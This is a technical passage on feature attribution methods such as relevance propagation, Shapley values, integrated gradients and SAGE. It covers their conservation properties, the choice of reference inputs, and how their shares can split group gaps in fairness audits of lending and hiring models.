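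Normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard spread, fail in the opposite direction. Doubling all the inputs to such a layer hardly changes its output, so the gradient × input attributions sum to almost zero. Ali and colleagues show that the fraction of relevance conserved is 1 − Var/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the signals and ε is a small constant in the layer. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 is conserved.

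They fix this by treating the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants while computing the explanation. Both layers then become linear, so the standard rule applies. On two test models, the sums of the relevances matched the outputs much more closely than before, with small discrepancies that they attribute to biases. Under plain gradient × input, the sums for one of the models were almost anticorrelated with its outputs.

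Ali and colleagues also tested how well the relevances rank words. They started from a blank text, restored the words in order of relevance and recorded how quickly the model's confidence in the correct class recovered. On short film reviews, the score rose from 0.847 with gradient × input to 0.908 with both repairs; a random order scored 0.664. Nearly all of the gain came from the normalisation repair, which reached 0.907 alone. Repairing conservation in a layer does not always improve the ranking, since on longer reviews the attention repair alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911.

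Fixing the attention weights also means that they receive no relevance, although they determine which words the model draws on. Achtibat and colleagues object to this and propagate relevance through the weights too. Their rule for multiplication splits relevance equally between the two factors. For softmax, they let a bias term absorb some of the relevance, because softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. The bias term can absorb a large amount. Suppose two tokens each have a score of 1 before softmax, and the first token's weight receives a relevance of 1 while the second's receives none. Their rule assigns 0.5 and −0.5 to the two scores, which sum to zero, so the bias term absorbs the entire 1. They accept this because most of the rules that enforce strict conservation at this step can become numerically unstable.

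Some methods left out other components entirely. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks, which make up much of a transformer. Other methods omitted the positional encodings, which represent each token's place in the text. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that ignoring the relevance of encodings added at the input violates conservation, and provides rules for several common types of encoding.

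They tested the rules on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions. If the relevances are right, removing the least relevant tokens first should change the output little. The error from this test was 63.4 with the new rules, compared with 68.9 with Achtibat and colleagues' method. Using relevance from positions alone gave a slightly lower error of 63.1. But each token's final score discards negative contributions, so the scores no longer sum to the output. An auditor can use them to rank tokens, but cannot treat them as shares of the output.

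### Same function, different relevances

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem that would remain even if every layer conserved relevance perfectly: two networks that compute the same function can assign different relevance to the same inputs. For example, suppose two networks multiply 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and relevance is split equally between the two factors at each multiplication. The network that multiplies 2 by 3 first assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three inputs, while the one that multiplies 3 by 4 first assigns 12, 6 and 6. Shapley values with a reference of zero would assign 8 to each input in both networks, because they depend only on the function.

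You and colleagues then built two small attention networks to classify handwritten digits. The networks had identical weights and outputs but multiplied in a different order. The relevances from Achtibat and colleagues' rules had a correlation of 0.79 between the two networks, but correlations of only 0.07 and −0.07 with the effect of deleting each pixel. Integrated gradients were identical for the two networks, as theory requires, but their correlation with the deletion effects was −0.37, so agreement between equivalent networks doesn't ensure that attributions match deletion effects either.

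The researchers compared the two ways of handling attention weights in BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, the rule that fixes the weights had a correlation of 0.52 with the effects of deleting single words, against 0.22 for the rule that propagates through them. On longer reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But when the researchers deleted many words in order of relevance, the rule that propagates through the weights did slightly better on the short reviews and worse on the long ones. These results come from one language model and a toy network, and deleting a word may itself disrupt the model's output. The arithmetic example matters more for audits than the correlations do. Two lenders could submit models whose scores match for every applicant, and relevance propagation could still report different shares for late payments because the lenders' engineers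 had arranged the multiplications differently.

### When the model's output is random

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this randomness affects the axioms behind Shapley values. In the paper, the features are parts of the prompt, and a program converts each answer into a number.

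| Method | Sum rule | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, new answer at every step | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Shapley values, stored answers | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Shapley values within a sliding window of features | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Removing one feature at a time | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The sum rule fails in the first row because its proof relies on terms from different features' attributions cancelling. With two features, A and B, the output for A alone is added in A's Shapley value and subtracted in B's, each time with a weight of one half. If the model returns 0.6 one time and 0.4 the other, the terms do not cancel and the attributions miss the correct total by 0.1. Averaging several answers each time reduces the error but may not remove it.

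Caching removes it by storing the first answer to each combination of features and reusing that answer whenever the combination recurs. All the terms then cancel, and the program makes fewer calls to the model. But the stored answers are still one random draw, so running the whole procedure again could give different attributions that also sum exactly. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the system look less random than it is.

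The failure in the first row is less serious for a population average than for a single prompt. If each answer is an independent draw, the errors average out to zero, so their effect shrinks as more prompts are averaged. Caching makes each individual sum exact, but the shares are still random.

In the last column, Naudot and colleagues interpret the null-player axiom conditionally: if adding a feature is never observed to change the output, its attribution is zero. When answers are random, adding a word that the model ignores will usually still coincide with some change, because the answers with and without it are drawn separately. Such a word generally gets a non-zero attribution, with or without caching. The axiom is formally satisfied, but an auditor cannot infer from a non-zero attribution that the model used the word.

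Their experiment also shows how much the meaning of attributions depends on the number used to represent the answer. They gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of symptoms and asked for the likeliest disease, treating each symptom as a feature. The number was the similarity in meaning between the answer to a partial list and the answer to the full list. Each patient's attributions therefore divide up a similarity to that patient's own diagnosis, which can differ from one patient to the next. Averages of these attributions over patients would still add up correctly, but they would not describe any single diagnosis.

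### Features that mean the same thing in every input

The same difficulty arises with the features. In the lender's table, "late payments" means the same thing for every applicant, so averaging the column makes sense. But a pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a horse's ear in another, and the fifth token of a review may be "not" or "film". An auditor can average the relevances at each pixel or position over a whole dataset, and the averages will sum exactly to the average output. But the auditor learns little from a large average at the fifth position about what content the model responds to. The third premise of the argument from exact sums, that an average is a feature's share of the aggregate, requires the same feature to exist across the population.

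In some data, every example has the same variables. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies relevance propagation to a model that forecasts from such data, and ranks the variables by their mean absolute relevance over many forecasts.

In other settings, researchers have to construct features that all cases share. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They computed Shapley values for every frame and word, then sorted them into three groups present in every case: video, question and answers. Their scores also use absolute values, and they depend on how one accounts for group size. For one model, FrozenBiLM, on a set of first-person videos, the video accounted for 9 per cent of the total. When the researchers compared the average frame with the average word in the question and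 the answers, the video's share was 31 per cent. An auditor asking whether the model neglects the video would need to decide in advance which figure to use, since neither is wrong.

A word that recurs in many texts can also serve as a shared feature. Ali and colleagues collected the relevances of people's names in film reviews to see whether a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative treated some names differently. They found no consistent difference between men's and women's names. Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed most strongly towards a positive classification, while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among those pushing most strongly towards a negative one. Ali and colleagues argue that this method is less open to confounding than counting how often a name occurs in reviews the model rates as positive, because it separates a name's contribution from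 that of the other words. The separation is imperfect, since a name's effect in a transformer can depend on the words around it and each name appeared in its own set of reviews. Replacing "lee" with "chan" in the same review would be a more direct test, but Ali and colleagues avoided artificial sentences because a model can behave erratically on text unlike its training data.

Relevance can also be assigned to parts of the model, which stay the same for every input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stops the backward pass at the attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, before it reaches the words. Each head's relevance can then be meaningfully averaged over many sentences, but the averages show which parts of the network matter, not which facts about the input do.

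### Clustering relevance maps

An audit of images can also work without averages. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues looked for groups of images on which a classifier seemed to follow the same strategy. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

They computed a relevance map for each image in a class, shrank the maps to a common size and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. A person then had to inspect only a few examples from each group instead of thousands of maps. One of the classifiers, an older type that summarises small patches of an image, was trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. For pictures of horses, some groups showed relevance on the horse and rider or on hurdles. In others, the relevance was mostly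 on a line of text at the bottom of the picture naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag. Ordinary accuracy tests did not expose the problem because the test pictures carried the tag too.

The researchers then checked this by editing images. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it reported a horse. The images in each pair differ only in the tag, so they show directly that the classifier uses it, as a responsive pair does in a test of a lending model. This evidence does not depend on the relevance maps being correct, because the researchers used the maps only to choose which edit to try.

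Averaging the maps would have hidden much of this, because the four fifths of horse pictures without a tag would have diluted its relevance. Clustering can work even if the relevances don't sum to the output, but it needs similar strategies to produce similar maps. The tag met that condition because it was in much the same place each time. A logo that appeared anywhere in the picture would have been harder to find.

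## Splitting the gap between two groups' average scores

With data such as loan applications, an auditor can sensibly average a feature's attributions over any group of people, and the averages still obey the sum rule. If r is the reference output, each person's attributions add up to f(x) − r. Averaging over everyone in group A gives an equation for that group, and the same step gives one for group B. Subtracting B's equation from A's removes r:

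mean_A(f) − mean_B(f) = Σⱼ [ mean_A(φⱼ) − mean_B(φⱼ) ]

The left side is the group gap, and each bracket on the right is one feature's share of it. The derivation uses only addition, so the equation holds exactly for any model and groups of any size, however strongly the features correlate. It requires only that both groups have the same reference inputs. If each group served as its own reference, its average attributions would sum to zero, and so would the shares, however large the gap.

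Suppose a lender uses the score 2·x₁ + x₂. Group A averages 1.0 on x₁ and 0.5 on x₂, while group B averages 0.5 and 1.5. Both groups have an average score of 2.5, so an audit of average scores would find no gap. The share of x₁ is 2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = +1, and the share of x₂ is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The split shows that two differences cancel, and that a gap of 1 would open if the lender dropped x₂ from the formula.

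Economists have split gaps in a similar way since 1973, when Blinder and Oaxaca published the method now named after them. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) explains that the method uses linear regression to divide a gap into two parts. One part comes from differences in the groups' average characteristics, and the other from differences in the regression coefficients, such as a year of schooling adding more to men's pay than to women's. The analyst must choose whose coefficients to apply to the differences in characteristics, and *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that this choice can reverse the conclusion. An audit of a single linear score avoids the problem because the same coefficients apply to everyone. The problem would return if a lender used different models for different groups. The model-agnostic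 method covers that case by using Shapley values for both parts of the gap.

### A simulated credit audit

SHAP's tutorial tests the split on simulated data, so the right answer is known. The program creates 10,000 applicants, about half of them women. It multiplies four hidden factors (income, income stability, spending restraint and consistency) to get each applicant's quality, and applicants in the lowest 40 per cent default. The model sees only four imperfect measurements: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Sex has no effect on who really defaults, so a significant gap in predicted risk must come from an error in the data or the model. Each scenario introduces different errors.

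| Scenario | Error or change | Gap in average risk score | Where the split puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Not significant | Nowhere |
| B | Women's income under-reported | Women higher | Reported income |
| C | Women's late payments under-reported | Women lower | Late payments |
| D | Women's defaults under-reported in the training data | Not significant | Nowhere |
| E | As D, plus a shopping score correlated with sex | Significant | Shopping score |
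| F | As E, plus women's job history under-reported | Not measurable | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |
| G | As F, plus sex as an input | Larger than in F | Sex and job history |

The split works most clearly in Scenarios B and C, where it identifies the misreported feature and the direction of the effect. Scenario F reproduces the cancellation in the linear example. According to the tutorial, the cancellation matters to individuals because women who do not shop at the brand in question lose from the error in job history and gain nothing from the error in the default records.

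The split is less informative about errors in the training labels. In scenario D, the records understate women's defaults, but none of the inputs is correlated with sex, so the model cannot reproduce the error and the attributions do not reveal it. In scenario E, the error appears in the shopping score's share, although the score is measured accurately. In scenario G, adding sex as an input separates the two kinds of error, because the shopping score's share moves to sex while job history's share does not change. But this diagnosis requires retraining the model with sex included, which an outside auditor usually cannot do.

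Even in scenario B, the auditor needs outside knowledge, because the attributions would look the same if women really earned less. The distinction matters because a lender can correct faulty records, but it is harder to decide how to treat a real difference in income. The program has a setting that lowers women's true incomes, which would allow a direct comparison, but none of the seven scenarios uses it.

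The simulation also avoids the hardest case for attribution, a model in which features interact. Its model adds up 500 decision trees that each split only once, for example on whether reported income exceeds a certain amount, so each tree depends on a single feature. The total is therefore additive on the log-odds scale that the tutorial uses, and Shapley values and integrated gradients would have to agree on the shares. The program multiplies the hidden factors, so they do interact, but the model cannot represent an interaction on that scale. Deeper trees could, and the shares would then depend on how the attribution method divides joint effects. The seven scenarios show that errors in the data appear under the right feature when there are no joint effects to divide.

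### Building the disparity into the game

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, start from the disparity instead of from individual scores. They code the protected attribute *a* as 0 or 1 and multiply each person's output by a weight that depends on the group:

g(x) = f(x) × (−1)ᵃ / p(a)

Here p(a) is the proportion of the population in that person's group. If women are a quarter of applicants and have a = 0, each woman's output is multiplied by 4 and each man's by −4/3. The average of g over the whole population is then the women's average output minus the men's. Begley and colleagues compute Shapley values for g and average them over everyone. This gives one number per feature, and these numbers sum to the group gap. The reference output cancels because the weights average to zero.

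For the basic gap, this construction gives the same numbers as subtracting average attributions. Each person's weight stays fixed while the features change, so the Shapley formula just multiplies that person's attributions by the weight. Its contribution is a method for explaining other measures of fairness. To explain a gap in error rates, for instance, the auditor changes the weights and averages only over people who had the same actual outcome. Ghosh and colleagues object to explaining measures that depend on actual outcomes, because doing so assumes that a person would have had the same outcome with different features. An applicant who repaid, for example, might not have done so with half the income.

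Begley and colleagues tested whether a developer could hide a disparity from their method. They trained a small neural network on the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only sex changed. The penalty eliminated the model's direct dependence on sex, and sex's share of the gap fell to zero. Yet the retrained model matched the original's predictions in more than 98 per cent of cases, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The shares of marital status and relationship (the person's role in the household) rose.

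They conclude that nobody can hide unfairness by manipulating these explanations, because the shares must still add up to the gap. Manipulation can't hide the total gap, but an auditor can measure it without attributions. An auditor uses attributions to find the shares, and the experiment shows that a developer can change the shares substantially while hardly changing the model's decisions.

Another of their experiments produced a real case of cancellation. They kept the original network unchanged and trained a second one to add a correction that reduced the gap. Shapley values are additive, so each feature's share in the corrected model is its share in the original plus its share in the correction. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost perfectly offset marital status and the other features. This model would pass a check of the gap alone, but an auditor concerned with disparate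 treatment would want to know that it achieves its small gap partly by using sex.

### Gaps at different points in the range

Two groups can have the same average and very different scores. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 2 and half scores −1. Both groups average 0.5, so the shares of the gap must sum to zero whichever method the auditor uses.

Ghosh and colleagues designed the metric in *FairCanary* to detect such differences. It ranks each group's scores separately, divides each ranking into the same number of equal bins, and compares the groups bin by bin, for example the lowest tenth of women with the lowest tenth of men. In the example, two bins are enough to show that the second group is 1.5 behind in the lower half and 1.5 ahead in the upper half. The sum rule applies within each bin, so the differences between the two groups' average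 attributions split that bin's gap exactly among the features. The same attributions can be used for any pair of groups.

Their case study does not use this feature, since it has only one bin and so measures the ordinary gap in averages. They simulated a model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, they deliberately introduced a data error that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree, which lowered each one's predicted salary by $20,000. The gap went from $156 in women's favour to $8,677 against them, and the attributions correctly assigned most of it to education. But the size of the change doesn't fit the paper's description of the data. If a fifth of job seekers have postgraduate degrees, as the paper states, the error should lower women's average predicted salary by about $4,000. The salary formula is a plain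 weighted sum, so this test, too, contains no interactions.

The earlier *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) compares whole distributions of scores, using the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. In the example, that distance is 1.5. Distances have no sign, so they do not add up across features as signed gaps do. In the linear score from the start of this section, suppose everyone has exactly their group's average features. The distance between the groups is then 1 for the attributions of x₁ and 1 for those of x₂, but 0 for the scores. The framework needs a separate Shapley game, with the distance as the payoff, to produce shares that sum to the total distance.

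The distances for single features can still be useful. *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* (2021) divides each distance into a part that favours a group and a part that disfavours it, so an auditor could see when a feature helps some women and harms others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also tests for equal treatment by comparing whole distributions of attributions between groups.

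### Splitting a correlation

The same algebra works for any weighted average of a model's outputs, provided that the weights stay fixed while the method divides up each output. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, use it to split the correlation between a model's predictions and the true values. Each person's weight is the amount by which their true value *y* exceeds the average, and the share of feature *j* is

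mean[ φⱼ × (y − mean(y)) ] / (σ_f σ_y)

where σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and of the true values. The shares sum to the correlation. As with the group gap, the weights average to zero, so the reference output drops out.

Lelièvre and Chen developed the method for neuroscience, where each input is a fixed location in the brain. In one application, a neural network used a scan of a person's visual cortex to estimate the contrast of the picture they were looking at, and its estimates correlated with the true contrast at 0.56. V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eye sees, had a strongly positive share, and the next areas, V2 to V4, had negative shares.

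A model can need an input that has a negative share. Lelièvre and Chen suggest that V2 and V3 correct overestimates from V1, and a small example shows that this is possible. Let x₁ be a signal plus noise, and let x₂ be the same noise plus half the signal, where the signal and noise are independent and have equal variance. A model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ gets exactly half the signal, so its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the signal. The shares are +2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Without x₂, the model would be left with x₁ alone, and the correlation would fall to 0.71. A negative share of a group gap doesn't show that the model would do better without the feature either. It means only that the feature's average attributions differ in the direction opposite to the gap.

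They also replaced integrated gradients with Shapley values for one classifier of handwritten digits, using 1,000 images, and the averaged maps differed negligibly.

### Sizes without signs, and the share of accuracy

Charts of feature importance often show mean absolute attributions, which need not add up to a difference in scores. In the linear example, suppose again that everyone has their group's average features, the groups are the same size and the reference is the average of the whole population. In group A, x₁ gets +0.5 and x₂ gets −0.5; in group B the signs are reversed. The mean absolute attribution is 0.5 for each feature in both groups. These figures add up to 1, although nobody's score differs from the reference output. Subtracting one group's figures from the other's gives zero for both features, instead of their actual shares of the gap between the average scores, +1 and −1.

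Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, regard the mean absolute attribution as a heuristic. Lundberg and Lee had earlier introduced SHAP. The paper's alternative, SAGE, measures how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy over a whole population. It uses a Shapley game based on the population's average loss, a measure of prediction error. The payoff of a set of features is the reduction in loss when the model is given those features, compared with always outputting its average prediction. SAGE scores sum to the total reduction in loss achieved with all the features.

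Suppose the outcome equals x₁, but the model predicts x₁ + x₂, where x₂ is pure noise with the same distribution as x₁. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They have the same mean absolute attribution, so an importance chart would rank them equally. The squared errors give a different picture:

| What the model knows | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| x₁ | 0 |
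| x₂ | 2 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding x₁ reduces the error by 1 whether it comes first or second, and adding x₂ increases it by 1 either way, so their SAGE scores are +1 and −1. The scores sum to 0 because this model is no more accurate than one that always predicts the average.

Averaging ordinary attributions could not have produced these scores, because squared error is not a weighted sum of outputs. Averaging attributions of each person's loss does give exactly the SAGE scores, but Covert and colleagues' sampling method, which estimates the population scores directly, needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations.

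To test the scores, they retrained models on thousands of subsets of features and compared each model's performance with the sum of its features' scores. On a credit dataset, the correlation was 0.957 for both SAGE and a permutation test, a simpler method that shuffles one feature at a time and records the loss of accuracy. On images of digits, it was only 0.49 for both. SAGE was never far behind the best method on the five datasets, but its advantage over shuffling was small. In a more practical demonstration, the researchers used a model that predicts the success of a bank's telephone marketing. When they corrupted the test data, by shifting every month by one or by recording call lengths in seconds instead of minutes, the corrupted feature's score dropped noticeably.

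An auditor can therefore use SAGE to look for broken inputs, but its scores do not divide a group gap among the features. A feature can improve accuracy and widen the gap at the same time. Begley and colleagues found that marital status contributed more than any other feature to their original model's accuracy and was also a major contributor to the disparity. Sarpong and Commey add that such scores do not necessarily show which features to keep. If two features are copies of each other, SAGE gives them equal credit, though the model would work with only one of them.

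The scores also depend on how the method fills in missing features. Covert and colleagues define SAGE using values that are realistic given the known features, and they acknowledge that this can give a feature credit even if the model never uses it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this as a defect. Ignoring correlations between features when filling in values prevents this, and Covert and colleagues do so in practice because realistic values are hard to generate.

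*xplainfi* (2026) provides SAGE in an R package. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops statistical inference for a variant of SAGE that doesn't need outcomes. It measures how closely predictions from some of the features match the model's output from all of them, and its scores sum to the variance of the model's outputs. The variant would suit a lender that made its loans too recently to know who will default.

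### Scores and decisions

Most people affected by a model care about its decisions, and splitting the gap in average scores doesn't always explain those. In the earlier example, everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 2 and half scores −1. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 0, it approves 100 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. The gap in average scores is zero, so the features' shares of it sum to zero and don't explain the 50-point difference in approval rates.

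Even the choice of scale can change which group appears to be ahead. Suppose a model outputs the log-odds of repayment. Everyone in one group is at 2, and the other group is split equally between 6 and −1. The second group has the higher average log-odds, 2.5 against 2. But if each person's log-odds are converted to a probability, the first group has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.63. Attributions would split the gap exactly on either scale, even though the gap favours the second group in log-odds and the first in probabilities.

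In the salary simulation by Ghosh and colleagues, the result of the four-fifths rule depends on the cutoff. The rule is an American guideline that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's as a sign of adverse impact. On the day of the data error, women's rate of exceeding $50,000 was 99 per cent of men's, because almost everyone exceeded it. The ratio was 85 per cent at $100,000 and fell below the limit only at $200,000, where it was 66 per cent. The researchers see this as a reason to compare scores. An employer with a fixed cutoff could reply that only the ratio at that cutoff describes what happens to its applicants.

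Begley and colleagues' shares sum to the gap between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. This equals the gap in approval rates only if the lender approves applicants at random according to those probabilities, so that an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.7 has a 70% chance of approval. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) makes the same distinction for accuracy. Its method attributes the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and the averages of these attributions split the accuracy of a classifier that draws its answers at random from its predicted probabilities. Most classifiers instead choose the most likely class.

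The direct solution is to attribute the decision, coded 1 or 0, instead of the score. The group sum rule then applies to selection rates. *Shapley meets Rawls* does this by first treating the two groups as the players and giving each a value based on its selection rate, then dividing each group's value among the features. The difference between the groups' values is the gap in selection rates divided by a baseline rate, so an auditor has to multiply the features' shares by the baseline to get percentage points. With a baseline of 0.5, for example, rates of 30 and 20 per cent produce a difference of 0.2, which converts to 10 percentage points.

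Two features with identical shares of the gap can affect the groups differently, so keeping the groups separate until the end helps in choosing a remedy. If income raises the approval rates of both men and women, but men's more, reducing its influence narrows the gap but lowers both rates. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its influence narrows the gap and raises women's rate.

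On census data, the paper reports that age and weekly hours disadvantage women, while marital status disadvantages men. It checks its findings by a majority vote among five rules for dividing the total that all satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity. The vote is weaker support than it seems because only Shapley values also satisfy the null-player axiom. The other four rules can assign part of a disparity to a feature that the model ignores, and those four form a majority.

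Attributing decisions instead of scores can also make the split depend on the method, even when the score is additive. Suppose a lender gives one point for a steady job and one for a clean record, and approves anyone with two points. Compared with a reference applicant who has neither, an approved applicant gets one point from each feature. But approval depends on having both, as the output of x₁²x₂ did. If everyone in one group has both features and everyone in the other has neither, the gap in average scores has only one reasonable split, but the split of the gap in approval rates depends on the method.

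## How the choice of comparison inputs changes each feature's share

The features' shares of a group gap add up to the same total whatever reference inputs the auditor uses, but the individual shares can change. A feature that is identical in both groups can receive half the gap.

Suppose a lender's model multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 for an applicant with a clean credit record and x₂ is 1 for a completed application form. Everyone in group A is at (1, 1) and everyone in group B is at (0, 1), so the groups differ only in their credit records. The model approves all of A and none of B, a gap of 1 in approval rates.

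If the auditor uses a blank form, (0, 0), as the reference, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give 0.5 to each feature for everyone in A. They give 0 to each feature for everyone in B, because completing the form has no effect without a clean record. Subtracting B's attributions from A's assigns 0.5 of the gap to the credit record and 0.5 to the form. If the auditor instead compares A directly with B, only the credit record changes, so it gets the whole gap.

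The split depends on the reference. With a reference of (r₁, r₂), the credit record's share is (1 + r₂)/2 and the form's is (1 − r₂)/2, so a reference with a half-completed form (r₂ = 0.5) gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. An all-zeros reference is also a realistic choice, since Sarpong and Commey note that many gradient-based implementations use one.

The form gets 0.5 because, compared with leaving it blank, completing it helps A and has no effect on B. If nobody had completed it, there would be no gap. But the groups don't differ in how they fill in forms, and an auditor would be wrong to infer from the 0.5 that they do.

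In an additive model, this cannot happen with either method, because each feature's share depends only on its own term. When features interact, the auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the reference inputs from the two groups.

### Using the two groups as the reference

Let φⱼ(x, r) be the attribution of feature *j* for input x when r is the only reference input. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows that when missing features are filled in from a set of reference inputs, the Shapley value of feature *j* is the average of φⱼ(x, r) over that set. Integrated gradients can be averaged over references in the same way.

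Swapping the input and the reference only changes the sign:

φⱼ(r, x) = −φⱼ(x, r)

Swapping the input x and the comparison input r reverses the sign of each feature's share. For Shapley values, each order of switching the features from r to x has exactly one reverse order, which leads from x back to r through the same intermediate inputs. Feature *j* has the same effect with the opposite sign in the reverse order, so its average over all orders also changes sign. For integrated gradients, the straight line and the slopes along it are the same in both directions, but the factor (xⱼ − rⱼ) changes sign.

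Let Mⱼ(P, Q) be the average of φⱼ(x, r) over all pairs with x from population P and r from population Q. The sign flip gives Mⱼ(P, Q) = −Mⱼ(Q, P), so Mⱼ(P, P) = 0. When a population is its own reference, each feature's average attribution is zero, not just the sum of those averages.

Suppose a proportion *p* of the reference inputs comes from A and the rest from B. The share of feature *j* is then

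Mⱼ(A, reference) − Mⱼ(B, reference)
= [p Mⱼ(A, A) + (1 − p) Mⱼ(A, B)] − [p Mⱼ(B, A) + (1 − p) Mⱼ(B, B)]
= (1 − p) Mⱼ(A, B) + p Mⱼ(A, B)
= Mⱼ(A, B)

The result is a direct comparison of everyone in A with everyone in B. It does not depend on *p*, so the auditor gets the same split using A alone, B alone or any mixture of the two. If a feature has the same value for everyone in both groups, it doesn't change in any pair, so its share is zero.

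The sum rule alone does not guarantee that each feature's average attribution is zero when a group is compared with itself. For example, one method always changes x₁ first and x₂ second. If f = x₁x₂ and half the group is at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1), comparing the group with itself gives average attributions of −0.25 for x₁ and +0.25 for x₂. These correctly sum to zero but wrongly suggest a difference. The proof also fails for observational Shapley values, which fill in missing features from their distribution given the features kept.

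An example from Merrick and Taly shows that the choice of reference can affect individuals and groups differently. A moving company's model recommends only men who are good at lifting. Half the applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40 per cent are men who are not, and 10 per cent are women, none of whom are good at lifting. The first two rows of the table show Merrick and Taly's attributions for one recommended man, and the other figures follow from the same formula.

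| Reference inputs | One recommended man: sex | One recommended man: lifting | Gap between men and women: sex | Gap between men and women: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| All four combinations equally | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Women only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Men only | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

For the recommended man, the attribution to sex ranges from 0 to 0.50, depending on the reference. Being male hardly distinguishes him from the actual applicants, nine in ten of whom are men, but it does distinguish him from the women. The shares of the gap are the same for every reference made up of actual men and women. They change only in the second row, where a quarter of the reference inputs are women who are good lifters, although no such women applied.

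### More than two groups

An auditor comparing two ethnic groups will often have a reference set that includes everyone else too. If a proportion *c* of the reference inputs comes from a third group C, the same algebra gives a share of

(1 − c) Mⱼ(A, B) + c [Mⱼ(A, C) − Mⱼ(B, C)]

In the lending example, if a fifth of the reference inputs were blank forms, the credit record would get 0.9 of the gap and the form would get 0.1. A small third group therefore does little harm unless its members are very different from the others.

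Leaving the third group out has its own drawback, because direct comparisons do not add up across groups. Let A be at (1, 1), B at (0, 1) and C at (0, 0), again with f = x₁x₂. Comparing A with B gives x₁ the whole gap of 1. Comparing B with C gives neither feature anything, since both groups score 0. Adding these results gives x₁ the entire gap between A and C, but comparing A with C directly gives each feature 0.5. With one reference for all three groups, the shares always add up, though a feature on which two groups agree may then receive part of the gap between them. When features interact, an auditor of several groups can't in general both make the shares add up and give no share to features on which two groups agree.

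### GroupShapley and GroupIG

*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) aims to explain why a model's outputs change over time or differ between two sets of data, and it starts by comparing the two populations instead of from individual explanations. GroupShapley, its method, takes two samples with the same number of rows and matches each row of the target sample with a row of the reference sample. Switching a feature replaces its whole column of reference values with the matched target values. The method then recomputes all the outputs, measures how far they moved from the reference outputs, and averages each feature's effect over all orders of switching.

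GroupIG moves the entire reference sample towards the target along a straight line and adds up the slopes. The model and the measure of difference must be differentiable. When the measure is the difference in average outputs, both methods give the average of the single-reference attributions over the matched rows.

A user can divide the data into players by row as well as by column, so that "location on Tuesday" and "location on Monday" are separate players.

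According to Shanbhag and colleagues, GroupShapley and GroupIG both keep the sum rule, linearity, symmetry, the null-player axiom and independence from a feature's units. GroupShapley also satisfies demand monotonicity and GroupIG satisfies proportionality, as do their individual counterparts. However, linearity in the model also depends on the measure of difference. One of the paper's examples compares the input (1, 2) with (0, 0) under the model x − y, using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the absolute difference between the two outputs. GroupShapley gives 0 to x and 1 to y. The same calculation would give 1 to x for the model x and 2 to y for the model −y, so the attributions for the separate models don't add up to those for x − y. They do add up when the measure is the difference in averages.

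Another of their examples has two populations of three people each and the model xz + y + z.

| | x | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Reference | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Target | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Target | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

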